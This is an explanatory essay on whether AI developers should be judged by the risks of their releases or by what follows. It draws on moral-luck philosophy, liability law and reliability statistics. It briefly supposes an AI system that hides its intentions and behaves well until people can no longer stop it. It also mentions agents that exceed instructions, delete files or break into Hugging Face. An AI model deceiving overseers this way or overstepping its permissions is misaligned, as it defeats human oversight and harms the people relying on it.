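# Judging AI developers by the risks they take rather than the outcomes that follow

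## What does it mean to judge a developer by the risk it took?

AI developers are the companies and laboratories that train AI systems and release them for other people to use. A developer has to decide whether to release a system before anyone knows what will happen, and some systems could do great damage through misuse or their own faults. Someone who later assesses the decision can judge it by how much risk the developer took with other people's safety or by what happened afterward. These judgments can differ, because a very risky release may turn out to cause no harm.

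Suppose that developers A and B release equally dangerous models, each good enough at hacking to help a criminal shut down a hospital's computers. Both companies got the same results from the same tests and fitted the same safeguards, and on that evidence each release carried a 2 per cent chance of a fatal attack. A's model is never used in a fatal attack. A gang gets round the safeguards on B's model and uses it in attacks that kill patients in several cities. A and B deserve the same judgement on the risk-based view, because they made the same choice on the same information. B deserves a worse judgement on the outcome-based view, because its release contributed to the deaths.

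Philosophers usually discuss this puzzle using examples of drunk drivers. In *Dilemmas, Luck, and the Two Faces of Morality*, Frick describes Lara and Ursula, who drive home equally drunk, each with a 0.02 chance of killing someone. Lara gets home safely, but Ursula runs over a child. Frick then adds Rita, who is far drunker, has a 0.40 chance of killing someone, and also gets home safely. Almost anyone will think Rita worse than Lara, so even people who care a great deal about outcomes give some weight to risk. People disagree about whether Rita is also worse than Ursula. Someone who gives most weight to results can judge Ursula the worst of the three, although Rita ran twenty times the risk, while someone who ignores results has to judge Rita the worst. Similarly, anyone who judges AI developers by risk has to be willing to say that a developer C, which released a model with a 40 per cent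 chance of disaster and was lucky enough to avoid one, behaved worse than B, even though B's release had victims.

### The basic terms

To impose a risk is to expose other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A driver who speeds past a school imposes a risk on the children even if she hits nobody. The size of a risk is usually calculated by multiplying how probable the harm is by how bad it would be. *Risk and Blameworthiness by Degree* (Placani and Broadhead, 2021) gives the example of a man who fires a ten-chamber pistol at a woman. If her death counts as a loss of 100, firing with one bullet in the pistol has an expected harm of 10, and firing with five has an expected harm of 50. Firing with five is therefore harder to justify and, if neither is justified, deserves more blame. Placani and Broadhead call the idea that blame rises with the risk imposed the "blameworthiness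 tracks risk thesis", but they find a limit to it. When someone wants the harm to happen, they deserve about as much blame whether the chance was 10 or 90 per cent. The thesis works best for agents who would rather nobody got hurt, as A and B presumably would.

Someone can judge developers by risk without measuring risk as probability times harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out that strict multiplication rules out special caution about large disasters. It ranks a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death (0.001 expected deaths) as worse than a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths (0.0005). A person who finds the second gamble worse can still judge developers by risk, giving catastrophes more weight than multiplication would.

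Judging a decision ex ante means judging it on what the agent could know at the time, while judging it ex post means taking the result into account. The same encyclopedia entry gives the case of an engineer who sends a very heavy load over an unreinforced bridge that has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing, and the bridge holds. The decision was terrible ex ante, but it was right if only the actual result counts, a conclusion the entry calls contrary to common moral intuitions. Most good accident investigators ask the ex ante question even though they arrive after the event.

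Resultant luck is luck in how an action turns out because of things outside the agent's control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes two otherwise careful people who forget to have their brakes checked. Both sets of brakes fail, but only one driver finds a child in the road. The drivers differ only in resultant luck. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether such luck can change how much blame someone deserves, a question known as the problem of moral luck.

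Recklessness and negligence are two ways of taking a risk badly. Many American states have drawn on the *Model Penal Code* (reproduced by UMKC School of Law) for their criminal law. It defines a reckless person as one who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and a negligent person as one who should have noticed such a risk but didn't. A developer is reckless if its own testers warn that the model can disable hospital networks and it releases the model anyway to beat a rival to market. It is negligent if it never tests for that ability when any careful developer would have.

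To be reckless, a risk must be unjustifiable as well as substantial. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the template's drafters as saying that a person can create even a substantial risk without recklessness in pursuit of a proper purpose, as a surgeon does. So taking a 2 per cent chance of disaster is not reckless in itself. If the benefits of the two models were great enough and there was no safer way to get them, A and B may both have acted well. In that case, neither is to blame on the risk-based view, even though people died in B's case. The view is fairer to unlucky developers as well as harsher on lucky ones, though critics of AI companies sometimes notice only the harshness.

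A near miss is an event that caused little or no harm but could easily have led to much greater harm. If a gang used A's model to enter a hospital's network, and a technician happened to cut the connection before the ventilators stopped, that would be a near miss, and the greater harm would be the patients' deaths. The label is not very informative until the speaker names that harm, including when it is applied to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A's quiet release, as first described, may not have been a near miss, since criminals may never have tried the model.

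### Three meanings of "the risk"

"The risk" of a release can mean what the developer believed, what its evidence supported, or what was physically possible, and these can differ widely. The 2 per cent in the example could refer to any of the three, though it sounds like a measurement of the model.

The philosopher Derek Parfit drew a matching distinction between senses of "wrong", which The Philosophers' Magazine's *not knowing everything that matters* explains with an example. A man throws a baby's candy in the dirt for his own amusement, unaware that it contains a deadly poison. His act is wrong given his beliefs but not given the facts, since it saves the baby's life. A kinder man, also unaware of the poison, lets the baby eat the candy, and the baby dies. His act is wrong given the facts but blameless given his beliefs. A third person sees that the label reads "poisonous to infants",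 fails to draw the obvious conclusion, and does nothing. His act is wrong given the evidence, whatever he believes.

A developer's own beliefs are a poor measure of the risk it took. If executives skim an alarming test report and sincerely conclude that the model is harmless, then by this measure they took no risk. Kenneth Simons, reviewing John Oberdiek's book *Imposing Risk* for the law journal Jotwell, reports Oberdiek's general objection that belief-based accounts cannot explain why anyone should fault a person who thought the danger was low because he ignored the signs that it was high. The measure is also hard to apply to a company, because its engineers and executives may believe different things.

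Physical possibility fails for a different reason, which is that a judge who uses all the facts ends up judging by outcomes again. In everyday speech, people do sometimes use "risk" to mean physical possibility. Someone may be unsure whether a grass snake is poisonous, but since grass snakes have no poison, there was never any risk of poisoning. Likewise, A might discover a year later that a hidden fault had made its model useless for attacking hospitals, and conclude that the release had been safe all along. But the more facts a judge takes into account, the less risk remains. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, observes that risky activities are risky largely because of what people do not know when they act. Once the facts include the fault in A's model and the gang that was waiting for B's model and would beat its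 safeguards, it was almost certain that B's release would kill people and that A's would not.

The risk-based view needs evidential probability, which is how likely an outcome was on the evidence available at the time. Burri proposes defining it as the degree of confidence that a conscientious and statistically competent reasoner would have on that evidence. Such a reasoner spends real time looking for relevant data and discards poor data. Oberdiek likewise argues for a duty to take reasonable care to find out the facts before acting. Under either account, a developer cannot reduce the risk it imposes by declining to test.

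The standard has a well-known weakness, which philosophers call the reference class problem. The probability of an event depends on which group of similar events one counts it among. Burri imagines a country where dog walking causes, on average, one serious accident per million hours. But the walker in her example has a pit bull, on a particular street and a particular lead. A careful reasoner knows that these details matter but has no figures for them. Burri concludes that moral rules about risk should not depend on an exact number for each individual act. Oberdiek proposes describing a risk in its gravest terms, so that a mine owner must consider the danger to miners and may not average it over everyone in coal country. Simons asks whether the owner should then use the still higher figure for inattentive miners, or for those with weak hearts, and finds no answer in Oberdiek's book.

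Developers have a harder time estimating risk than dog walkers do, because a new kind of model has no ten-year accident record. The 2 per cent figure was assumed for the example, and in a real dispute the two sides would argue over it. But A and B can be compared without settling the number. They had the same evidence, so a careful reasoner would assign the same probability to both releases.

### Four separate judgements

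People who ask whether B "deserves worse" than A often combine several questions: whether the release was wrong, how much blame the developer deserves, whether anyone should impose a penalty, and who owes compensation to whom. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished most of these. Placani and Broadhead describe his scheme in *Risk and Responsibility in Context*. In law, a person may be liable to be punished or to pay compensation, and the moral counterparts are deserving blame and being bound to make amends.

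A developer can deserve little or no blame for a release that was wrong on the facts, for example if a contractor forged the safety tests so well that no reasonable check would have caught it. People who are equally to blame may also deserve different penalties. Henning Jensen, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, holds that a careless driver who hits a child and one who does not are equally culpable, but he would demand punishment or compensation only from the driver who did the harm. He argues that everyone takes some careless risks, and that a society that penalised all of them would set a standard of care nobody could live by. Others give practical reasons for the law to punish completed crimes more heavily than failed attempts, such as the need to balance deterrence against privacy. Hart was unconvinced, and asked why a criminal who is just as dangerous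 and wicked should get less punishment because the harm happened not to occur. The Model Penal Code is partly in line with his view, and for some offences sets the same punishment for an attempt as for the completed crime.

Outcomes matter most when deciding compensation. A has no victims, so there is nobody for it to compensate. Frick explains that morality involves two points of view. One is the agent's, from which we judge how well or badly someone behaved, and Lara and Ursula may have behaved equally well or badly. The other belongs to the people affected. It concerns whether the agent wronged them and how seriously, and here the actual result matters enormously. Ursula's victim has a complaint against her that nobody has against Lara, and the bereaved families likewise have a complaint against B.

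A person can therefore consistently be risk-based about one judgement and outcome-based about another. She might hold that A and B acted equally wrongly, deserve equal blame and should pay equal fines, but that only B owes money to the families. If Jensen's position were applied to developers, A and B would be equally to blame, but only B would be fined. Someone else might think B is more to blame because its actions led to deaths, and still want a regulator to fine both companies the same amount, because fines are meant to change what developers do before anyone dies. When two people disagree about A and B, it helps to find out which of the four judgements they disagree about.

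Ordinary negligence law already considers both risk and outcome. According to Placani and Broadhead, whether someone fell short of reasonable care depends partly on the foreseeable likelihood of harm, how serious the harm would be, and how burdensome the precautions were. These factors can all be assessed before any harm occurs, so A and B would be judged the same on them. But someone whose carelessness injures another person faces a claim for damages that an equally careless but luckier person escapes.

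### Strict liability

Strict liability, a duty to pay for harm caused without proof of fault, looks like the purest form of outcome-based judgement. American law applies it to abnormally dangerous activities and manufacturing defects, among other things. If it applied to AI releases, B would have to pay for the deaths and A would pay nothing, regardless of how careful either had been. But as Simons notes, such a rule can require someone to compensate without implying that they should have acted differently, so B's liability would not show that B did anything wrong.

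Yet one purpose of the rule is to change conduct before any harm occurs. Suppose the attack on the hospitals would cost B $10 billion in damages. If the chance of an attack is 2 per cent, B's expected payment is $200 million. Extra safeguards that cut the chance to 1 per cent would save B $100 million in expected payments, so it has a financial reason to install them if they cost less than that. A has the same incentive on the day of its release, even though only the developer whose release leads to harm will have to pay. So someone who judges blame entirely by risk can still favour a law that makes developers pay only after harm occurs. But the incentive is limited by what the developer has to lose. A company with $1 billion in assets can lose no more than that, whether the damage is $10 billion or $1 trillion.

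## Why not wait and judge by what happens?

In most of life, people learn how dangerous something is by seeing what happens. A court that waits for an accident knows who was hurt and how badly, and it can often find out why. It also avoids penalising companies for dangers that turn out not to exist. Anyone who wants to judge AI developers sooner has to explain what is wrong with waiting, and the usual explanation is that the worst disasters would be too large. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

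1. People judge developers in order to blame those who behaved badly, compensate those who were harmed, and deter developers from taking similar risks.
2. After a large enough catastrophe, there may be nobody left to blame, compensate or deter.
3. The prospect of a judgement afterwards does not give developers enough reason to be careful beforehand.
4. Smaller outcomes along the way do not reliably show which developers are risking a catastrophe.
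5. So a judgement that waits for the catastrophe comes too late, and people have to judge developers by the risks they take.

Only extinction would literally leave nobody alive. The table compares three disasters, using an illustrative value of $10 million per life and assuming the developer responsible is worth $1 trillion.

| | Attacks on hospitals | A pandemic that kills ten million people | Human extinction |
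|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | $10 billion | $100 trillion | $80 quadrillion |
| Share the developer could pay | All of it | 1 per cent | One eighty-thousandth, with nobody to receive it |
| Who could judge afterwards | Courts, regulators and the public | The same, if institutions still work | Nobody |
| Could the judgement make developers more careful in future? | Yes | Yes, after ten million deaths | No |

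Waiting can work for the hospital attacks, although some patients die before anyone acts. After the pandemic, survivors could still blame the developer and imprison its executives, but the bereaved families would get almost nothing. Only extinction would make judging entirely useless, because no one would be left to do it. The argument against waiting is therefore stronger when the possible harm is greater, and someone who doubts that AI could cause extinction may still accept a weaker version of it.

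The argument is practical and leaves the problem of moral luck open. Someone who believes that outcomes affect how much blame a developer deserves could still agree that it is too dangerous for society to wait for them.

### What a developer stands to lose

Strict liability deters less when the harm is greater than everything the defendant owns. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Shavell (1986) observed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one.

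In Shavell's model, an injurer chooses how much to spend on care, x, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But under strict liability, an injurer whose assets y are smaller than h, and who considers only his average losses, minimises x + p(x)y. He therefore takes too little care, or none if he is poor enough. He may also do things he should not do at all. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because the utility can lose no more than its assets.

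The gap is far wider for extinction. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, so a firm worth $1 trillion can lose at most one eighty-thousandth of the harm. A safeguard that cut the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $80 trillion to humanity but only $1 billion to the firm, so a firm that considered only its own finances would refuse to pay $2 billion for it. The $80 quadrillion figure is crude and leaves out future generations. But the problem starts with much smaller disasters, because at $10 million a life, the firm's whole value covers only 100,000 deaths.

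Shavell shows that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where an injurer pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose a firm with $1 billion in assets has a 2 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in harm, and a $15 million safeguard would halve that chance. Under strict liability, the firm can lose at most its $1 billion in assets, so the safeguard reduces its expected payments by only $10 million and the firm does without it. Under negligence, if proper care includes the safeguard, installing it removes the firm's entire expected liability of $20 million, so the firm installs it. Negligence gives the firm a stronger incentive because liability depends on its conduct as well as the harm, but a suit for damages still comes after the harm.

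Some of the remedies Shavell considers would also fail for the largest harms. Compulsory insurance helps only up to the amount insurers can pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the limit of commercial cover at about $20 billion, which is one four-millionth of $80 quadrillion. The threat of prison can influence people who do not fear bankruptcy, but no one could be imprisoned after extinction, so the law would have to punish the dangerous conduct itself. Safety regulation also applies before any accident, though Shavell warns that it works only as well as the regulator's rules.

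Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doubts that limited assets are the main problem. He thinks the largest technology companies could pay a $20 billion claim, though many start-ups could not. He was writing in 2025, and some of the start-ups have grown enormously since. He also objects that the standard model assumes companies care only about the money they have now, and not about future profits or anything besides money. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident.

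Extinction is the clearest case of a loss that the standard model leaves out, because the executives would die too. If they believe the danger is real, that gives them a much stronger reason to be careful than any award of damages could. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) argues that the most successful developers are probably the ones that most underestimate the risks. He calls this a form of the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. A developer that sees little danger has little reason to slow down, so it is likely to get ahead. If the true risk is 1 per cent and the leading developer believes it is 0.1 per cent, its fear of any later consequence will be about a tenth as strong as it should be.

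### What twenty clean releases prove

If a developer accused of recklessness has released twenty models and nothing terrible has happened, that record is only weak evidence in its favour. Suppose its critics think each release carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the developer thinks the figure is 0.1 per cent. The probability of twenty releases without a catastrophe is about 82 per cent (0.99^20) if the critics are right, and about 98 per cent if the developer is right.

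Both sides should have expected a clean record, so the record does little to settle their dispute. It favours the developer's figure by only about 1.2 to 1. An observer who started out thinking the two figures equally likely should now think the developer's figure about 55 per cent likely to be right. The difference still matters a great deal, because at 1 per cent per release a catastrophe is more likely than not by the seventieth release.

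Surgeons face the same difficulty when no patient has yet suffered a disastrous complication from an operation. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a rule for such cases. After n operations without the complication, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. If the risk were any higher, n operations in a row without the complication would have less than about a 5 per cent chance of happening. A developer would need about 300 independent trials without a disaster to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below 1 per cent, and about 30,000 to conclude that it is below one in 10,000. Twenty such trials would rule out only risks above about 14 per cent at the same confidence level.

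Treating that upper limit as the best estimate of the risk would be unfair. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper about events that have not yet happened, recommends using all the available information and warns that trying to be conservative can backfire in later decisions. Suppose an assessor ignores what she knows and starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After twenty clean releases, she would give the next twenty only a 51 per cent chance of all being clean, which is probably far too low. She would do better to start from the test results, the safeguards and what she knows about likely attackers. But then most of her judgement would rest on evidence available before the release, which a risk-based judge would have used anyway.

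The calculations so far also assume that each release is independent of the others, like another roll of the same die. Engineers who assess safety-critical software have studied what happens when tests may be related. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives examples in which a cautious assessor's confidence grows more slowly as clean tests accumulate, peaks, and then falls towards zero. Confidence falls because a very long clean run can be a sign that the tests are all repeating one another.

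*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) has a more encouraging result for a nuclear reactor's protection system. If the system might have no faults at all, every test it passes increases confidence, though by less than if the tests were independent. That result is hard to extend to AI models, since few people would seriously suggest that a large language model has no faults. A developer's releases are also related, because they often share training methods and safeguards. All twenty may have gone well because no capable criminal had yet tried to misuse any of them.

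The record is also less useful because releases differ. If the first fifteen of the twenty models were too weak to shut down a hospital, only the last five releases tested the safeguards against that. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes research on carrying safety evidence over from an old version of a self-driving car to a new one, on the assumption that the change was an improvement. That assumption may be reasonable for a car with repaired brakes, but it is much less safe for a new AI model that can do more harm, even if its safeguards are better.

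When software fails a test and its makers fix the fault, they can discard the old results and start counting again from zero, or keep the failure in the count and assume the repair made no difference. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports a finding by Littlewood and Wright that the second approach is stricter. So a developer that patches a model after an incident, and then counts only the weeks without an incident since the patch, is judging itself too generously.

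### Records that only survivors can read

Clean records may also mislead because anyone who reads one must have survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, explain the worry using volcanoes. If 100 planets each had a 50 per cent chance of an enormous eruption, and inhabitants had only a 10 per cent chance of surviving one, then on average 50 planets would have an eruption and the inhabitants of 5 of them would survive. Including the 50 planets without an eruption, 55 would still have inhabitants to study the past, and only 5 of those, about 9 per cent, would have an eruption in their history. Inhabitants who took 9 per cent to be the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

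The error in estimates based on history grows as the event becomes deadlier. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that people should have "no confidence" in such estimates for events that would certainly extinguish humanity. They were writing mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids, but the same worry seems to apply to AI. If a release killed everyone, nobody would be left to look back on it, however reckless the developers had been.

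Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that people should go by the evidence they have, even if they could not have had different evidence. He imagines a Martian, in no danger from Earth's volcanoes, who finds no fatal eruptions in Earth's history over a very large number of generations. She should conclude that fatal eruptions are rare. Someone on Earth with the same historical records has essentially the same evidence and should conclude the same.

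Thomas also explains where the factor of 5.5 comes from. If people knew that the risk was 50 per cent in every period, they should expect survivors to find eruptions in only about 9 per cent of past periods. But people who are trying to work out the risk should also consider that, if it were that high, their chance of surviving twenty periods would have been about six in a million. Their survival is therefore strong evidence of a lower risk. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a good guide if the record is long enough. He expects some philosophers to dispute his assumption that people should reason from known chances in the ordinary way even when the result affects how many people will ever exist. His conclusion still seems right, since it would be odd for the Martian and the Earthling to draw different lessons from the same history.

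If Thomas is right, twenty releases without a catastrophe still favour the developer's figure by 1.2 to 1, even if the catastrophe is extinction. But his argument does not change the fact that someone who waits for extinction before blaming a developer will never blame one, however large the risks developers take. Suppose 1,000 developers on 1,000 planets each take a 10 per cent risk of extinction. Everyone survives on about 900 planets, where people who judge by outcomes clear the developer, and nobody is left on the other 100 or so to find the developer at fault.

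### Would small failures come first?

The best reply is that nobody has to wait for the worst disaster, because dangerous technologies usually fail in small ways first. These failures are frequent and people can learn a lot from them. Suppose the critics again estimate a 1 per cent chance per release, this time of a minor accident, and the developer estimates 0.1 per cent. One accident in twenty releases would favour the critics' estimate by about 8 to 1, which is much stronger evidence than twenty clean releases would give the developer. Judges could therefore watch for small harms and act on those.

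*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes an engineering method called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys self-driving cars in stages. The small initial deployment limits the risk, and safe driving during it gives the company grounds to expand. An AI developer could similarly give a model to a few hundred vetted users before releasing it to everyone. Trout adds that if smaller catastrophes are correlated with existential ones, measures that prevent the smaller ones should also reduce the existential risk.

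Small failures can warn of large ones only if they have the same causes and happen more often, and if people notice them and have time to respond. Attacks on hospitals mostly meet these conditions. A gang that can shut down twenty hospitals has probably already shut down one, and that hospital's staff will have noticed. Accidents with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, may often meet these conditions too. An agent that exceeds its instructions is likely to delete one company's files before it does something much worse.

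Some catastrophes might give no warning that an outcome-based judge could use. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance but concedes that it has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce "warning shots". He does not list those risks, but an engineered pandemic could be one. A contagious disease spreads by itself, so there may be few outcomes between a failed attempt and a global outbreak. If the police arrested someone who had asked a model for help and failed to make the pathogen, the arrest would be a valuable warning, but an outcome-based judge would have no harm to count.

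An AI system that hid its intentions, and could tell when people were able to stop it, might behave well until they no longer could. Its record would look excellent right up to the catastrophe. AI systems may not behave this way, but a clean record could not rule it out. A sudden jump in ability could also leave people without warning. If millions of people got access on the same day to the first model that could cause a disaster, the first failure might be very large. Releasing the model in stages would reduce this danger, but it would help much less against a system that was waiting for wider access.

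Other harms come with plenty of warning, but courts cannot easily use it. Weil thinks AI-generated misinformation and election interference are unlikely to lead to liability claims. He also gives the example of a developer that publishes details of its model, which helps its rivals catch up and pushes the leading companies to hurry and take less care. If that led to a disaster, its connection to the publication would be too remote for a court to hold the first developer liable.

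Even when small failures do come first, people have to look beyond their outcomes to use them as warnings. If a break-in at a hospital does $50,000 of damage before a technician stops it, the outcome is a $50,000 loss. To see it as a warning that ventilators could stop in several cities, people have to ask what else could have happened and how likely it was, which means judging the risk. Weil relies on the same reasoning when he proposes punitive damages for near misses, since the court would be responding to a much larger harm that never occurred.

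## Is a developer less to blame if the gamble comes off?

Suppose neither A nor B had a good enough reason for its release, so both deserve some blame. The problem of moral luck is whether B deserves more blame because people died.

### Control and ordinary blame

The modern debate began with two articles from the 1970s, both called *Moral Luck*, by the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams. Nagel (1979) starts from Immanuel Kant's idea that a good will keeps its full worth even if bad luck stops it from achieving anything. More generally, it seems wrong to judge people morally for what they do not control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Control Principle and adds the corollary that we should not morally judge two people differently if they differ only in ways they do not control. A woman who steps on your toes because someone pushed her is not to blame. By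 the same principle, A and B deserve equal blame, because neither controlled whether a gang would attack.

Nagel then points out how often people judge otherwise. In one of his examples, a driver who forgot to have his brakes checked will blame himself only slightly if nothing happens, but will blame himself for the death if he kills a child. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, as he races upstairs, that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it hasn't. Because he knows this before he learns the outcome, Nagel thinks his verdict is a moral judgement and more than a reaction to bad news. B's executives could likewise have said on the day of the release that they would have done something terrible if the model went on to kill patients.

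In cases of negligence, Nagel suggests, people seem to set blame by multiplying the agent's fault by the seriousness of the outcome. He cannot mean this literally, because then any agent who caused no harm would deserve no blame. That would clear both A and C, even though C took a 40 per cent chance of disaster. Even Nagel's driver blames himself a little for neglecting his brakes when nobody gets hurt. So a defender of moral luck has to assign some blame for the risk and more for the harm, and explain why the harm adds any.

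Nagel offers no solution. He thinks the Control Principle is part of what people mean by moral judgement, but that applying it consistently would leave almost nothing to judge. An officer in a Nazi concentration camp might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. People's characters also depend heavily on things they did not choose. The same problem arises for a developer D that would have released the same model as A, on the same evidence, if a fire had not destroyed its data centre. If luck should make no difference to blame, it is hard to see why D should be blamed less than A.

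### The case for equal blame

Enoch and Marmor, in *The Case Against Moral Luck*, defend the Control Principle using two equally drunk drivers much like Lara and Ursula. Arnold gets home safely, and Brian kills a pedestrian. People who say that Brian did something worse may mean that his drive was a worse event. Enoch and Marmor agree that it was, but argue that this does not show he is more to blame, since an earthquake that kills more people is also a worse event and nobody holds it morally responsible.

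They may instead mean that Brian killed someone, that Arnold didn't, and that people are responsible for what they do. Enoch and Marmor reply that people are responsible for their actions only under some descriptions of them. If the pedestrian was about to invent a cure for AIDS, then Brian also prevented the cure, but few people would hold him morally responsible for millions of deaths. So the fact that Brian killed someone isn't enough to show that he is to blame for the killing as well as for driving drunk.

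They hold that responsibility for a consequence depends on how foreseeable or likely it was on the information the agent had. Applied to the two developers, their argument runs as follows:

1. A developer is to blame for something only to the extent that it is morally responsible for it.
2. Its moral responsibility depends on what it controlled and what it could foresee when it released the model.
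3. A and B controlled the same things and could foresee the same things.
4. So A and B are equally to blame.

Most defenders of moral luck would reject the second premise, and Enoch and Marmor acknowledge that they assume it. They think it is plausible enough that opponents need strong reasons to reject it.

Michael Zimmerman, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, distinguishes how many things someone is to blame for from how much they are to blame. He uses this distinction to answer the objection that B is to blame for deaths and A is not. In his view, B is responsible for more things than A, including the deaths, but both are responsible to the same degree. A prosecutor could bring more charges against B without thinking its executives any worse than A's.

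Zimmerman also accepts the implication that troubled Nagel. He would say that D is as much to blame as A if it would freely have made the same release, even though there is nothing that D is to blame for. This is hard to believe, and Hartman, in *Accepting Moral Luck*, objects that such blame would make no sense to the person blamed. He imagines Charles, who has never gambled recklessly but would lose the family's savings at a casino if he lost his job. An angel tells his wife Jan this, and she blames him. Charles still has his job, disapproves of such gambling and has no idea what Jan is protesting about. D's executives would be similarly baffled if the public blamed them for a release that never happened. But someone can reject blame for hypothetical releases and still think A and B equally to blame, because A did release its model.

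### Bad outcomes as evidence

People may blame B more because they take the deaths as a sign that B was careless. Norvin Richards and others have used this idea to explain why moral luck seems to exist. Observers rarely know exactly how careful someone was, so they reasonably use the result as a clue. Suppose half of all developers are careful and run a 1 per cent chance of a fatal attack, while the other half are careless and run a 10 per cent chance. If a developer's model is involved in a fatal attack, the probability that the developer was careless rises from 50 to about 91 per cent. If there is no attack, it falls only to about 48 per cent. So people who knew nothing else about A and B would have good reason to suspect B much more.

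But A and B took the same care, and once an investigator has established that, the deaths are no further evidence of how careless they were. In other cases, good evidence about what a developer did could outweigh the result entirely. Enoch and Marmor note that there could be strong evidence that lucky Arnold was the more reckless driver. In practice, investigators usually read a company's files only after something has gone wrong, so A's carelessness may never be discovered. Experiments on outcome judgements give Richards some support, since people who see only one case often seem to infer negligence from the harm.

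Matt Talbert has a different argument for equal blame, based on philosophers' disagreements about causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two assassins who shoot the same victim. In one version either shot would have killed him, and in another he dies only because both hit. Theories of causation differ on which version has each assassin contributing more to the death. Talbert finds it implausible that we must settle that dispute to know how blameworthy the assassins are. He concludes that a person's causal contribution doesn't affect how much they are to blame, and that the outcome therefore doesn't either. Similarly, suppose the gang that used B's model could have used a rival's just as easily. Philosophers might disagree about whether B's release then contributed less to the deaths, but B's executives would have made the same choice for the same reasons.

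In a 2019 paper, Enoch starts instead with rationality. When a basketball coach chooses who takes the last shot of a tied game, people can judge her choice by the players' chances of scoring, whether or not the ball goes in. Enoch argues that moral judgement can work the same way, and that how well someone chose is a better guide to their future conduct than a single result. A regulator deciding whether to trust A or B with an even more dangerous model would have the same reason to worry about both.

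### The case for blaming B more

Michael Moore, a leading defender of moral luck, bases his argument on feelings that others try to explain away. People resent those who cause harm more than those who merely risk it, and feel guiltier when they cause harm themselves. Moore thinks the best explanation is that those who cause harm really are more to blame. His argument is weaker if people resent them more because they take harm as evidence of carelessness. But that explanation does less to explain the guilt of someone who already knows exactly how careless he was.

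Moore also questions whether the Control Principle uses "luck" and "control" in their ordinary senses. In everyday speech, a gunman whose bullet hits its target controls what he does, even though a sudden hurricane could have blown the bullet off course. Only a freakish result counts as luck. By that standard, B could not dismiss the deaths as bad luck, because its own tests had revealed the risk of this kind of attack. Moore's point is a good reply to a developer that calls every accident unforeseeable, but it is a weaker reason to blame B more than A, because A's tests had revealed the same risk.

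Moore's other main argument is that nobody can consistently exclude luck in results while allowing luck elsewhere. Most people accept that A, which released its model, is more to blame than D, whose data centre burned down. If luck matters there, Moore asks, why should it not also separate A from B, given that "luck is luck"? Hartman, who also believes in moral luck, thinks this assumes what Moore needs to prove, because the dispute is about whether the two kinds of luck matter equally.

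Hartman has tried to improve the argument with an example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of three people who intend to commit murder. Sneezy sneezes before she can pull the trigger, Off-Target fires but a bird intercepts the bullet, and Bulls-Eye fires and kills her target. Hartman argues that Sneezy is less to blame than Off-Target, and that because Off-Target and Bulls-Eye are related in a similar way, this is some evidence that Off-Target is less to blame than Bulls-Eye. Critics reply that Sneezy may be just as bad as Off-Target, since she had the same intention and plan. Eduardo Rivera-López accepts that luck affects blame only where the practice of holding people responsible would be impossible otherwise. It would be very hard to hold anyone responsible without considering the situations they faced, but people can easily judge a choice without counting its results.

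D's case also differs from Sneezy's because Sneezy had already decided to kill, whereas D may never have made any decision about release. This helps the risk-based view. A exposed people to danger, while D exposed nobody. This difference is partly a matter of luck, but a judge of risk can take it into account because it is a difference in what each did to other people, and A and B do not differ in that respect.

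Perhaps the most promising case for blaming B more comes from Michael Otsuka. He thinks people can be to blame only if they could have avoided all blame, but that once they freely take a wrongful risk, they can be more to blame the more harm results. A careful driver who kills a dog that runs into the road is unlucky but not to blame. A reckless driver has chosen to gamble, and Otsuka thinks he is more to blame if he kills the dog. B also chose to gamble, and could have avoided blame by keeping its model private, so on this view it is not unfair for its blame to depend on chance.

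The choice to gamble certainly helps explain why B should bear some of the cost, but it is less clear why it should make B's choice worse. If two people bet their children's school fees on horses and only one wins, both have behaved badly. The loser has a much worse problem to put right, but his decision was no more selfish or stupid than the winner's. The case for equal blame therefore seems stronger, though it relies on the intuition that people should not be blamed more for what they could not control. Someone who does not share that intuition can reasonably reject the argument.

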